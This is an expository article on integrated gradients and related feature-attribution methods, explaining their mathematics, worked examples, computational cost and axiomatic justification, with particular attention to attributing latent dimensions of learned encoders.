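# Integrated gradients for the latent dimensions of a learned representation

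## Encoders, embeddings and gradients

Feature attribution explains a number computed by a neural network. It gives each element of the network's input a score for its contribution to that number. Researchers developed most attribution techniques on classifiers, networks that sort images or patients into categories people have already named. Integrated gradients, a 2017 technique based on derivatives, is among the best known.

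Many networks turn an image, a sentence or a tissue sample into a list of numbers rather than a category, and other programs use the list to group, search or predict. An analyst can apply the same techniques to any single number in the list to see which parts of the input affected it. The calculation works without difficulty, but the analyst usually doesn't know what the number represents, and so gets a detailed explanation of an unidentified quantity.

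### From 48,000 genes to thirty numbers

After training, an ordinary neural network is a fixed function that turns the same input numbers into the same output numbers every time. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) describes its basic unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Many such units side by side make a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the final outputs are close to the desired ones. Each element of the network's input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the activity of a gene, is called an input feature.

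An encoder is a network, or part of one, that maps an input to a list of numbers for later use. Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez (2026), in *Deep Learning‐Based Multimodal Fusion of Whole‐Slide Images and RNA Sequencing*, built one for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They started from RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in a piece of tissue, with about 48,000 genes per patient. The encoder turned each patient's measurements into 30 numbers, which are the patient's embedding, or representation. Each position in the list is a latent dimension, so latent dimension 7 is the seventh number in every patient's embedding.

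How does a network learn to summarise when nobody shows it a correct summary? The usual trick is the autoencoder, which couples the encoder to a second network, the decoder, that tries to rebuild the original input from the embedding. In the notation of Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, the encoder computes

z = f(x)

from the gene measurements x, and training pushes the decoder g towards

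x ≈ g(f(x)).

Training doesn't use diagnoses or cell types. Because z is much shorter than x, the two networks can reconstruct x well only if z keeps the information most useful for reconstruction. After training, people often discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

If the encoder and decoder can only take weighted sums, the autoencoder amounts to principal component analysis. The meaning of z is then fairly easy to inspect, because each latent dimension has one fixed weight per gene. With a nonlinear encoder, a gene's influence on a latent dimension can depend on the levels of all the other genes, so a single fixed weight can't describe it. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the drawback of this added flexibility is that the individual latent dimensions become hard to interpret biologically. They remain hard to interpret even when there are few of them, as in scVI, a widely used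 autoencoder for single-cell data that has ten by default.

### Slopes, and tables of slopes

If the activity of one gene increases slightly while the other 47,999 stay fixed, latent dimension 7 may rise, fall or stay the same. The change in latent dimension 7 per unit of increase, for a very small increase, is its partial derivative with respect to that gene, written ∂z₇/∂xᵢ for gene i.

Parr and Howard work through a function small enough to do by hand, f(x, y) = 3x²y. Hold y still, and ordinary calculus gives 6xy as the derivative with respect to x. Hold x still, and the derivative with respect to y is 3x². At the point x = 1, y = 1 these come to 6 and 3, so raising x by 0.01 raises f by about 0.06, and the same nudge to y raises it by half as much. The gradient is just the two partial derivatives written in a row:

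∇f = [∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y] = [6xy, 3x²].

A gradient has one entry per input feature and belongs to a single output number. An encoder has many output numbers, hence many gradients, and stacking them gives the Jacobian. Its entry in row j and column i is

Jⱼᵢ = ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ,

the slope of latent dimension j with respect to input feature i. (Some software stores the same table turned on its side.) Adding a second function to the example, g(x, y) = 2x + y⁸, produces this Jacobian at x = 1, y = 1:

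| | slope with respect to x | slope with respect to y |
|---|---|---|
| f = 3x²y | 6xy = 6 | 3x² = 3 |
| g = 2x + y⁸ | 2 | 8y⁷ = 8 |

Each row of the table shows how one output responds to every input, and each column shows how one input affects every output. For the glioblastoma encoder, the table for one patient has 30 rows and about 48,000 columns, or about 1.44 million slopes. Each patient has a different table because the slopes of a curved function change from place to place. In the toy example, moving y from 1 to 2 changes the 8 in the bottom corner to 1,024. The gradient at one input accurately describes how the function changes very close to that input, but it can be badly wrong farther away.

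### Turning a gradient into a picture

The step from gradients to pictures is short. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had a network that gave every photograph a score for each of 1,000 classes, and they wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on one of those scores. They began with the easy case, a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels:

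S(I) = w·I + b.

Here a pixel's importance is the size of its weight in w. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but near any particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it well. This approximation is the first-order Taylor expansion, and its weights are the entries of the gradient at I₀.

A saliency map, a method introduced in 2013, shows how sensitive a class score is to each pixel of a photograph. Each pixel's brightness is the largest absolute value of the score's gradient across that pixel's colour channels, so a small change to a bright pixel would move the score more than the same change to a dark one. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the saliency map as the gradient of the class score, but warns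 that the raw maps tend to be noisy.

Early evidence linked the bright pixels in a saliency map to the object in the picture. Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 object-localisation contest, using saliency maps and a standard colour-segmentation step to draw the boxes. Their network had been trained to classify images and had never been trained on boxes. Its error rate was 46.4%, well above the 29.9% of the winner, which had been trained for the task, but lower than the 50.0% of the purpose-built system the same group had entered the year before.

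### Which number to explain

Every such map explains one number. A network with 1,000 class scores has 1,000 gradients for the same photograph, so the analyst has to choose among them. With a classifier, the choice is easy. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) observe in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that the analyst uses the score of the true class if its label is available, and otherwise the score of the class the network rates most probable. Either way, the analyst relies on labels both to pick the number and to know what it means.

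Their illustration is an idealised risk predictor for prostate cancer, which takes a patient's measurements and outputs the probabilities of dying with and without treatment. A doctor can meaningfully ask, without computing any derivatives, which measurements drive either probability, or which drive the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

Instead of predicting an outcome, an encoder might place its inputs on a plane with coordinates h₁ and h₂, so that an analyst can look for clusters. The gradient of h₁ is no harder to compute than the gradient of a mortality risk, but the axes themselves give no reason to choose h₁ over h₂ or the difference between the two. If age turned out to have the largest influence on h₁, the analyst would still not know what h₁ represents.

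Simonyan and colleagues noticed the difficulty in 2013. They knew which output unit to visualise because their network had trained on labelled classes. An earlier team working with an unsupervised network had still needed a separate set of annotated images to find the unit that responded to a given class.

Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, argue that most explanation methods were designed for a specific prediction task and so cannot be applied directly to embeddings from self-supervised training, where a network learns from unlabelled data. They instead treat each latent dimension as an output and take its gradient, which gives one map per dimension. By their estimate, most embeddings have between a hundred and a thousand latent dimensions, too many to inspect individually, so they merge the maps into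 one. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compute a single score per input feature, the label-free importance, by a different method.

Merging frees the analyst from choosing a latent dimension but does not explain any individual one. An analyst who wants to explain a particular dimension needs to know how arbitrary the axes are. Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities*, trained autoencoders and several older compression methods on three collections of gene-expression data, with 2 to 200 latent dimensions. Except in principal component analysis, the dimensions had no inherent order. Retraining from different random weights also produced different features, so "latent dimension 12" identifies a feature only within one particular trained network.

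The axes are sometimes meaningful. Dimension 12 of one 50-dimensional autoencoder in the same study separated neuroblastomas (a childhood cancer) with extra copies of the gene MYCN from those without, and it did the same for laboratory cell lines not used in training. Way and colleagues found this by testing their dimensions against tumours whose MYCN status they already knew, and without that information they could not have told this dimension from the others.

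*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) describes an autoencoder that compresses a whole magnetic resonance scan of the brain into eight numbers. It warns against identifying any of these numbers with the hippocampus or another structure without an explicit localisation analysis, because a single number may combine information from all over the brain.

An attribution map seems suited to such an analysis because it would show, for example, which parts of the scan drive the fifth number. Which input features drive a given latent dimension is a separate question from whether knowing them reveals what the network has represented there. Even the first question is hard to settle. In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) compute attributions for the coordinates of the two-dimensional plots biologists use to view their data, and they point out that there is generally no set of true attributions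 to check the results against.

### Where a network looks and what it encodes

A saliency map does not explain what a network does with the pixels. Saying that it shows where the network is "looking" is a harmless metaphor as long as readers understand this limit. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" are almost the same. She argues that saliency maps tend to pick out edges, which are in the same place whichever class is examined. Since the map fits both classes equally well, it cannot be the reason for preferring the correct one.

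Even a sensible attribution map can mark the relevant region without showing which features the network used there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, studied a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. For three faces of very different ages, the attribution maps all highlighted the region around the eyes. By tracing relevance through individual hidden units and collecting the images for which those units mattered most, they found that the network had picked up large irises and round eyes in the youngest face, the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the middle one, and mainly wrinkles in the oldest. Similarly, a bird classifier's map for a northern flicker, a woodpecker, marked its black eye and red stripe but did not show whether colour or shape had counted.

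In all these cases the reader knows what the output means, such as a breed, an age group or a species, and can use that to help interpret the map. The meaning of a latent dimension isn't given. Crabbé and van der Schaar discuss images of simple shapes that vary in position, size and other ways. A network can work out both position and size from a shape's edges. If one latent dimension tracked how far to the left a square lies and another tracked its size, the maps of both could highlight the same outline. Each map would correctly show which pixels matter, but nobody could tell from the two maps which dimension was position and which was size.

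## How integrated gradients works

A saliency map contains the gradients at the input itself, where a trained network's output is often nearly flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, give the example of a photograph that an image classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. The classification hadn't depended on those pixels, so the gradients were a poor guide to what mattered.

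They traced the problem to saturation, in which an output flattens once the input contains plenty of evidence for it. They scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero to normal and recorded the score of the top class at each step. Every curve levelled off, most of them by the time the photograph reached about a fifth of full brightness. Most of the change in score therefore happened among very dark copies of the photograph, and the gradient at the original photograph doesn't reflect it. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients from all the copies.

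### From baseline to input

The method took its standard form a year later, when Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The calculation needs a single output number F, the input x to be explained, and a second input x′, called the baseline, against which the method measures every attribution. When people blame an event on a cause, they usually have in mind what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents the cause's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for photographs, and for text they replaced each word's vector with zeros. They advise picking a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. A later section discusses why choosing a good baseline is difficult.

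With the baseline in hand, the analyst draws a straight line from x′ to x. The points on it are

x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

If the baseline is black, the point at α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. At each point the analyst computes the gradient of F, then averages each feature's slopes over the whole line and multiplies the average by the distance that feature travelled:

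IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope, since α covers an interval of length one. A slope is a change in output per unit of input, so multiplying it by the feature's distance from its baseline value gives an attribution in the units of the output. The attribution is positive if moving the feature away from its baseline value raised the output on balance, and negative if it lowered it. A feature that already has its baseline value gets zero because the distance is zero.

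Computers can't visit every point on a line, so in practice a sum replaces the integral:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

The approximation divides the line into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. One backward pass computes the gradient with respect to all the features, so the calculation takes m passes through an unmodified network.

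The 2017 definition assumes that F lies between 0 and 1, as a class probability does, but the calculation only requires F to be a single number with a gradient. For a network with several outputs, the user of the software described in Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* specifies the index of the output to explain.

### Why the attributions add up

The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property, completeness, follows from ordinary calculus. Write h(α) for the output at the point α of the line:

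h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)).

At the two ends, h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x). When α increases by a tiny amount, feature i moves by that amount times (xᵢ − xᵢ′), and the output changes by the slope times the move, added up over the features. This is the chain rule:

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of h′ from 0 to 1 equals h(1) − h(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one integrated gradient per feature, so

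F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x).

The general version, for any smooth path, is called the fundamental theorem for line integrals. A hiker walking north-east up a hill can similarly split each metre of climb into a part due to the northward movement and a part due to the eastward movement. The two totals add up to the height gained. This would also be true on a winding trail, though the split between north and east might differ.

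Neural networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative totals with zero) have kinks, where no gradient exists. Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with this by requiring F to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that these conditions don't guarantee that integrating the gradient gives the change in F. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point. Integrating its slope gives 0 instead of the actual increase of 1.

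The repaired proof requires two stronger conditions. F must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, which rules out the staircase. F must also have a gradient at almost every point of the integration path. The function max(x, y) meets the first condition but fails the second on a path along the line x = y, because it has no gradient anywhere on that line. The repaired proof is enough to establish completeness for common networks.

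### Two functions worked by hand

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient times the input is also 0.

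Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a finite number of points. With five steps, it takes the gradients at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where they are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, which gives an attribution of 0.8. Completeness requires 1, so the remaining 0.2 is numerical error. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96 and the error falls to 0.04. We can calculate this error from the computed attribution and the outputs at the two ends of the line, without knowing the correct attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking it every time and adding steps if it is too large.

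The second function has two inputs that work only together:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0).

The gradient of x₁x₂ is [x₂, x₁]. At the point α on the line from the zero baseline, both inputs have a fraction α of their final values, so the gradient there is [αx₂, αx₁]. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so each input's attribution is x₁x₂/2. At (2, 3) the output is 6 and each input gets 3. At (1, 100) each gets 50, even though x₂ is a hundred times x₁. This seems fair, since the output is zero if either input is zero.

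Multiplying each input by its final gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first input and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second at (2, 3), a total of 12, which is twice the actual output. Each input's slope is calculated with the other input at its full value, so this method credits the whole product to each of them.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves a general rule that covers this case. If multiplying all the inputs by any positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ, then integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals gradient times input divided by k. For the product of two inputs, k is 2, which explains the halves. For a ReLU network without bias terms, k is 1, so a single gradient gives the exact integrated gradients without a sum, but only with the zero baseline. The paper also reports that removing the biases from ordinary networks reduced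 accuracy surprisingly little in two applications.

### Slopes and contributions

The plain gradient isn't a failed version of integrated gradients, because it answers a different question. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

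C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

Someone with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment, because its slope is 10 and the first investment's is only 1.05. But suppose the person has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the final $115,000 came from. The first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000, so the first now ranks higher. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one.

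In a linear model like this, gradient times input and integrated gradients agree. They come apart once the function bends:

| | C at (100,000, 1,000) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | x₁x₂ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 and 10 | 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 and 10,000 | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Change in output from the zero baseline | 115,000 | 1 | 6 |

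Gradient times input can still be useful when speed matters. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models that offers gradient times input for a quick look and integrated gradients for a slower, more accurate one. On the paper's weather model, gradient times input also did well at finding the inputs that drove a forecast, although its scores needn't add up to any particular total.

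### How many gradients it takes

The computation required is about the number of steps times the computation for one gradient, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) sets out for bank forecasting models. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of the right total. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system they described as highly nonlinear.

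Later figures vary even more. The weather model that Lucatelli and colleagues studied has about 4.8 million input numbers, yet four steps recovered 96% of the change in output for the median case among the fifty worst forecasts. Some cases missed the 5% mark, and Lucatelli and colleagues suggest eight steps for anyone with a suitable graphics processor. Language models tend to need far more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested 100 to 1,500 steps on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, and settled on 500 for three of them and 1,000 for the fourth, Qwen. The final calculation in *XU-RS* (2026), which compared a prompt with 128 different references, took 73,216 gradient evaluations. The computation also adds up when developers want attributions at every step of training, and Hesse and colleagues cite an earlier project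 in which this made training thirty times slower.

A better summation rule can reduce this work. The trapezoidal rule includes both ends of the line and gives each half weight. With five steps, it gives exactly 1 on the saturation example, partly because the kink falls halfway along the line. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which Seldon's usage example applies with 50 steps, spaces its points unevenly and weights them so that m points integrate any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly. For x₁x₂, the slope grows linearly along the path, so one point in the middle is enough. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this property in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, where they designed networks for graph data that compute only polynomials. With three of their polynomial blocks, four gradients give the exact integral, apart from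 rounding.

An exact answer is also possible for ordinary ReLU networks, but it can take thousands of gradients. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant along a stretch of the line and then jumps. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found all the jumps, took one gradient per stretch and weighted it by the stretch's length. The saturation example has two stretches, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, so it needs two gradients. The three image classifiers in the paper needed about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 on average.

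The exact values made it possible to test the usual advice to add steps until the attributions add up to the correct total. At that point, the attributions were still off by an average of 24%, 25% and 45% in the three networks. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 steps, getting consistently within 5% of the exact attributions took an average of about 140 to 270 steps with a simple sum that samples the start of each step, and 90 to 220 with the trapezoidal rule.

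How can the total be right when the parts are wrong? Errors in different features can cancel. Add a second input to the saturation example, one that has no effect until it passes 1:

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1).

From (0, 0) to (2, 2), the output rises from 0 to 2, and the exact attributions are both 1. Five steps give 0.8 for the first input, as before, and 1.2 for the second. These sum to exactly 2, so the completeness gap is zero even though each attribution is off by 0.2. A large gap proves that there is a numerical error, but individual scores can be wrong even when the gap is small. It is safer to also double the number of steps and check whether the scores change.

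The check is useless for some variants. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's output probability among its layers, adds up the actual changes in output from step to step instead of the gradients. Those changes sum to the right total with any number of steps, even one, so a correct total doesn't show whether the calculation is accurate.

### The first demonstrations

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of network in 2017. On photographs, its maps looked better than those from gradient times input at highlighting the distinctive parts of an object. For a network that graded the severity of diabetic eye disease from retinal scans, the attributions concentrated on a few lesions. They were positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it, and the team concluded that the network was using the lesion boundaries.

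Two of the networks processed text. One classified questions by the type of answer they called for. Its attributions highlighted some sensible cues, such as "total number" for a numerical answer, but also a spurious one, the name "charles" for a yes-or-no question. In the translation system, the attributions for the German "und" fell mostly on the English "and", and those for "Morgen" on "morning".

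The most convincing case came from chemistry, where networks predicted whether a molecule would act on a given biological target. In one network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. By examining the network's design, the team found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. So any two atoms of the same element with the same numbers and types of bonds had to contribute equally. The team could confirm this fault independently of the attributions, whereas most of the other examples rely on the maps looking reasonable.

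Sundararajan and colleagues tried a more systematic test in 2016. They blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels in each of 150 photographs, a tenth of each picture, and the class score fell further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients than by the plain gradient. But a photograph full of black specks is unlike anything in the training data, and they acknowledged that the score might drop for that reason alone. By 2017 they had concluded that no experiment they could think of would show whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the network or an unnatural test image, so they decided to argue from axioms instead.

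## The axioms and how far they single out the method

An axiom here is a property that an attribution method should have on every network, so a method that lacks one is faulty even if its maps look sensible. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a set of axioms in 2017 and argued that integrated gradients is the natural method to satisfy them all. It does satisfy them, but so do other methods, and two steps in the argument for preferring it turned out to be wrong.

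### Six requirements

In the table, F and G are functions with a single output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline.

| Axiom | Requirement | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ in one feature only and F(x) ≠ F(x′), that feature's attribution is not zero. | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so x must get a nonzero score. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every possible input have the same attributions. | A network that computes x₁ + x₁ and one that computes 2x₁ must agree. |
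| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. | For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², x₂ gets 0. |
| Linearity | The attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G. | Doubling the output doubles every attribution. |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). | For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (2, 3), they sum to 6. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions. | For x₁ + x₂ passed through an S-shaped curve, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both get the same. |

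Integrated gradients depends on F only through its slopes. These depend on what a network computes, not on how its units are arranged, so equivalent networks get equal attributions. A feature that never affects the output has a slope of zero everywhere, which gives the dummy property. Linearity holds because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes. Two symmetric features that are equal at the baseline and at the input stay equal along the straight line between them, so their average slopes match. Sensitivity follows from completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the others don't change along the line and get zero, so that feature's attribution equals the whole change in the output.

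### How other methods fall short

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity test because the function is flat at x = 2. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods that alter how a signal passes back through a ReLU, fail it as well. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a small network:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

With x₁ fixed at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. Both methods still give x₂ a score of zero, because they discard the negative signal that reaches its ReLU.

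DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation get round flat stretches by taking large steps. They replace the slope at the input with a ratio of finite changes, measured from a baseline, and pass the credit back through the network one layer at a time. This rescues sensitivity but breaks implementation invariance. Consider a second network:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The totals entering the outer ReLU in f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero, so the two networks compute the same function. From (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. In f, the total entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, twice as much as the output. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of the two inputs, 3 and −1, and reports 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the network subtracts the constant from x₁ before the outer ReLU, so the contributions are 2 and −1. The total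 then rises by the same amount as the output, and DeepLIFT reports these contributions unchanged. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the fault to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios of finite changes. The ratios multiply correctly in a simple chain, where each step has one input and one output, but can fail to do so when a unit combines several inputs. The fault matters because chance differences in starting weights can lead training to either arrangement, and an explanation shouldn't depend on those differences.

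Other layer-by-layer methods can also give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) discusses Deep SHAP, which divides credit fairly at each layer and then combines the results. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃, with every input at 1 and every baseline value at 0. Deep SHAP gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ credits of ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. Both answers also break symmetry, since the three inputs are interchangeable, whereas integrated gradients gives each input ⅓.

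### Shared costs and paths

Economists had studied the same problem for decades. Suppose several towns build a reservoir together and must split F(x₁, …, xₙ), the cost of meeting their demands for water. In one solution, from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book, all the demands grow from zero in proportion, and each town pays its average marginal cost along the way, multiplied by its demand. This method is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

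The demands could also grow on some other schedule. Any path γ from x′ to x gives a path method, which charges each feature for whatever its own movement adds to the output:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt.

In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) gave a direct proof that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. A method is additive if a participant's share of two bills together equals its share of one plus its share of the other. An earlier working paper by Friedman explicitly includes the dummy axiom and states that any additive method satisfying it is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many. The weights are the same for every cost function, and the paths are monotone, meaning that each feature moves from its baseline value to its final value without reversing direction.

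### The argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks. Their case for integrated gradients has four premises:

1. An attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. By Friedman's theorem, only path methods satisfy all four.
3. A method should also treat symmetric features alike.
4. The straight line is the only path that does so.

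They acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy every axiom. Shapley values, discussed below, are such an average. So even if all four premises were true, integrated gradients would be unique only among methods that follow a single path.

The function x₁x₂ gives the clearest example of why the straight line is favoured. Lerma and Lucas point out that, on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it. Along the curve x₂ = x₁², these areas are ⅓ and ⅔, although the two features are symmetric. Some bent paths also split the square equally. To rule those out, the 2017 proof takes a stretch of the path where one feature has a larger value than the other and constructs a symmetric function that changes only there. The feature with the smaller value gets more credit, so the path violates symmetry for that function.

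### Paths that turn back

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) refuted the premise that only path methods satisfy the axioms. Friedman's theorem applies to smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when demand rises, and to methods that never charge anyone a negative amount. These assumptions are reasonable for sharing the cost of a reservoir, but a network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be positive or negative. Without the ban on negative shares, the axioms also permit paths along which a feature's value reverses direction.

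Their counterexample uses the function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points. A monotone path must keep x₂ at 0, so both attributions are 0, and averaging over monotone paths also gives 0. A path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives different attributions. Raising x₂ to 1 has no effect because x₁ is still 0. Raising x₁ to 1 then takes the output from 0 to 1, and lowering x₂ brings it back to 0. The attributions are therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. They have the correct sum, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms, but no average of monotone paths can produce these attributions.

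The attributions can be arbitrarily large. If a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) first goes clockwise around the edge of the unit square n times and then follows the straight line, the attributions for x₁x₂ are ½ + n and ½ − n. For n = 10, they are 10.5 and −9.5, which still add up to 1.

Completeness no longer guarantees sensitivity either. For the function x₁x₂ − x₁, the output falls from 0 to −1 over the same detour from (0, 0) to (1, 0). All of this change is attributed to x₂ and none to x₁, even though only x₁ differs between the endpoints.

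The formal definition of path methods from 2017 doesn't exclude paths that turn back, but Friedman's theorem doesn't support the premise when it is widened to include them. Lundstrom and colleagues left that wider claim as an open conjecture. Such paths can arise naturally when an analyst attributes an output to a network's hidden units. The analyst integrates along the path that the hidden units follow as the input moves away from the baseline, and a hidden unit may well rise and then fall along the way.

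### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues closed the gap by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its final value never lowers the output. The detour violates it on x₁x₂, because it gives x₂ a score of −1 even though no step from the baseline towards the input lowers the output.

With this addition, Friedman's result carries over. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. To make a network's output resemble a cost, the proof shifts and flips the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases, then adds a weighted sum of the features, with weights large enough that the output never decreases. For x₁x₂ − x₁, adding x₁ is enough. Friedman's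 theorem then applies to the new function. Dummy and completeness fix the attributions of the added sum, and linearity allows us to subtract them. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks, provided that almost all of the paths lie almost entirely off the kinks.

The premise about symmetry had a separate fault. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features share both a baseline value and a final value. Lerma and Lucas observed that a method could follow the straight line in those cases and curve in all others. The formula they gave as an example doesn't always produce the monotone path they intended: between (0, 0) and (1, 3), it initially runs backwards. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, offer a cleaner one, for features between 0 and 1:

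γᵢ(t) = xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × t^((xᵢ − xᵢ′)²).

Features that change by equal amounts move together along the path, so the method preserves symmetry. But the path from (0, 0) to (1, ½) bends, and for x₁x₂ the method attributes 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, whereas integrated gradients attributes 0.25 to each. Straight lines remain the simplest choice, and Lerma and Lucas didn't conclude that anyone should abandon them.

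Practical methods also use bent paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that adapts to the network and proves that symmetric features get equal attributions if their values agree everywhere along the path. Such a method can break linearity, because the path for F + G may differ from the paths for F and for G. It therefore falls outside Friedman's family.

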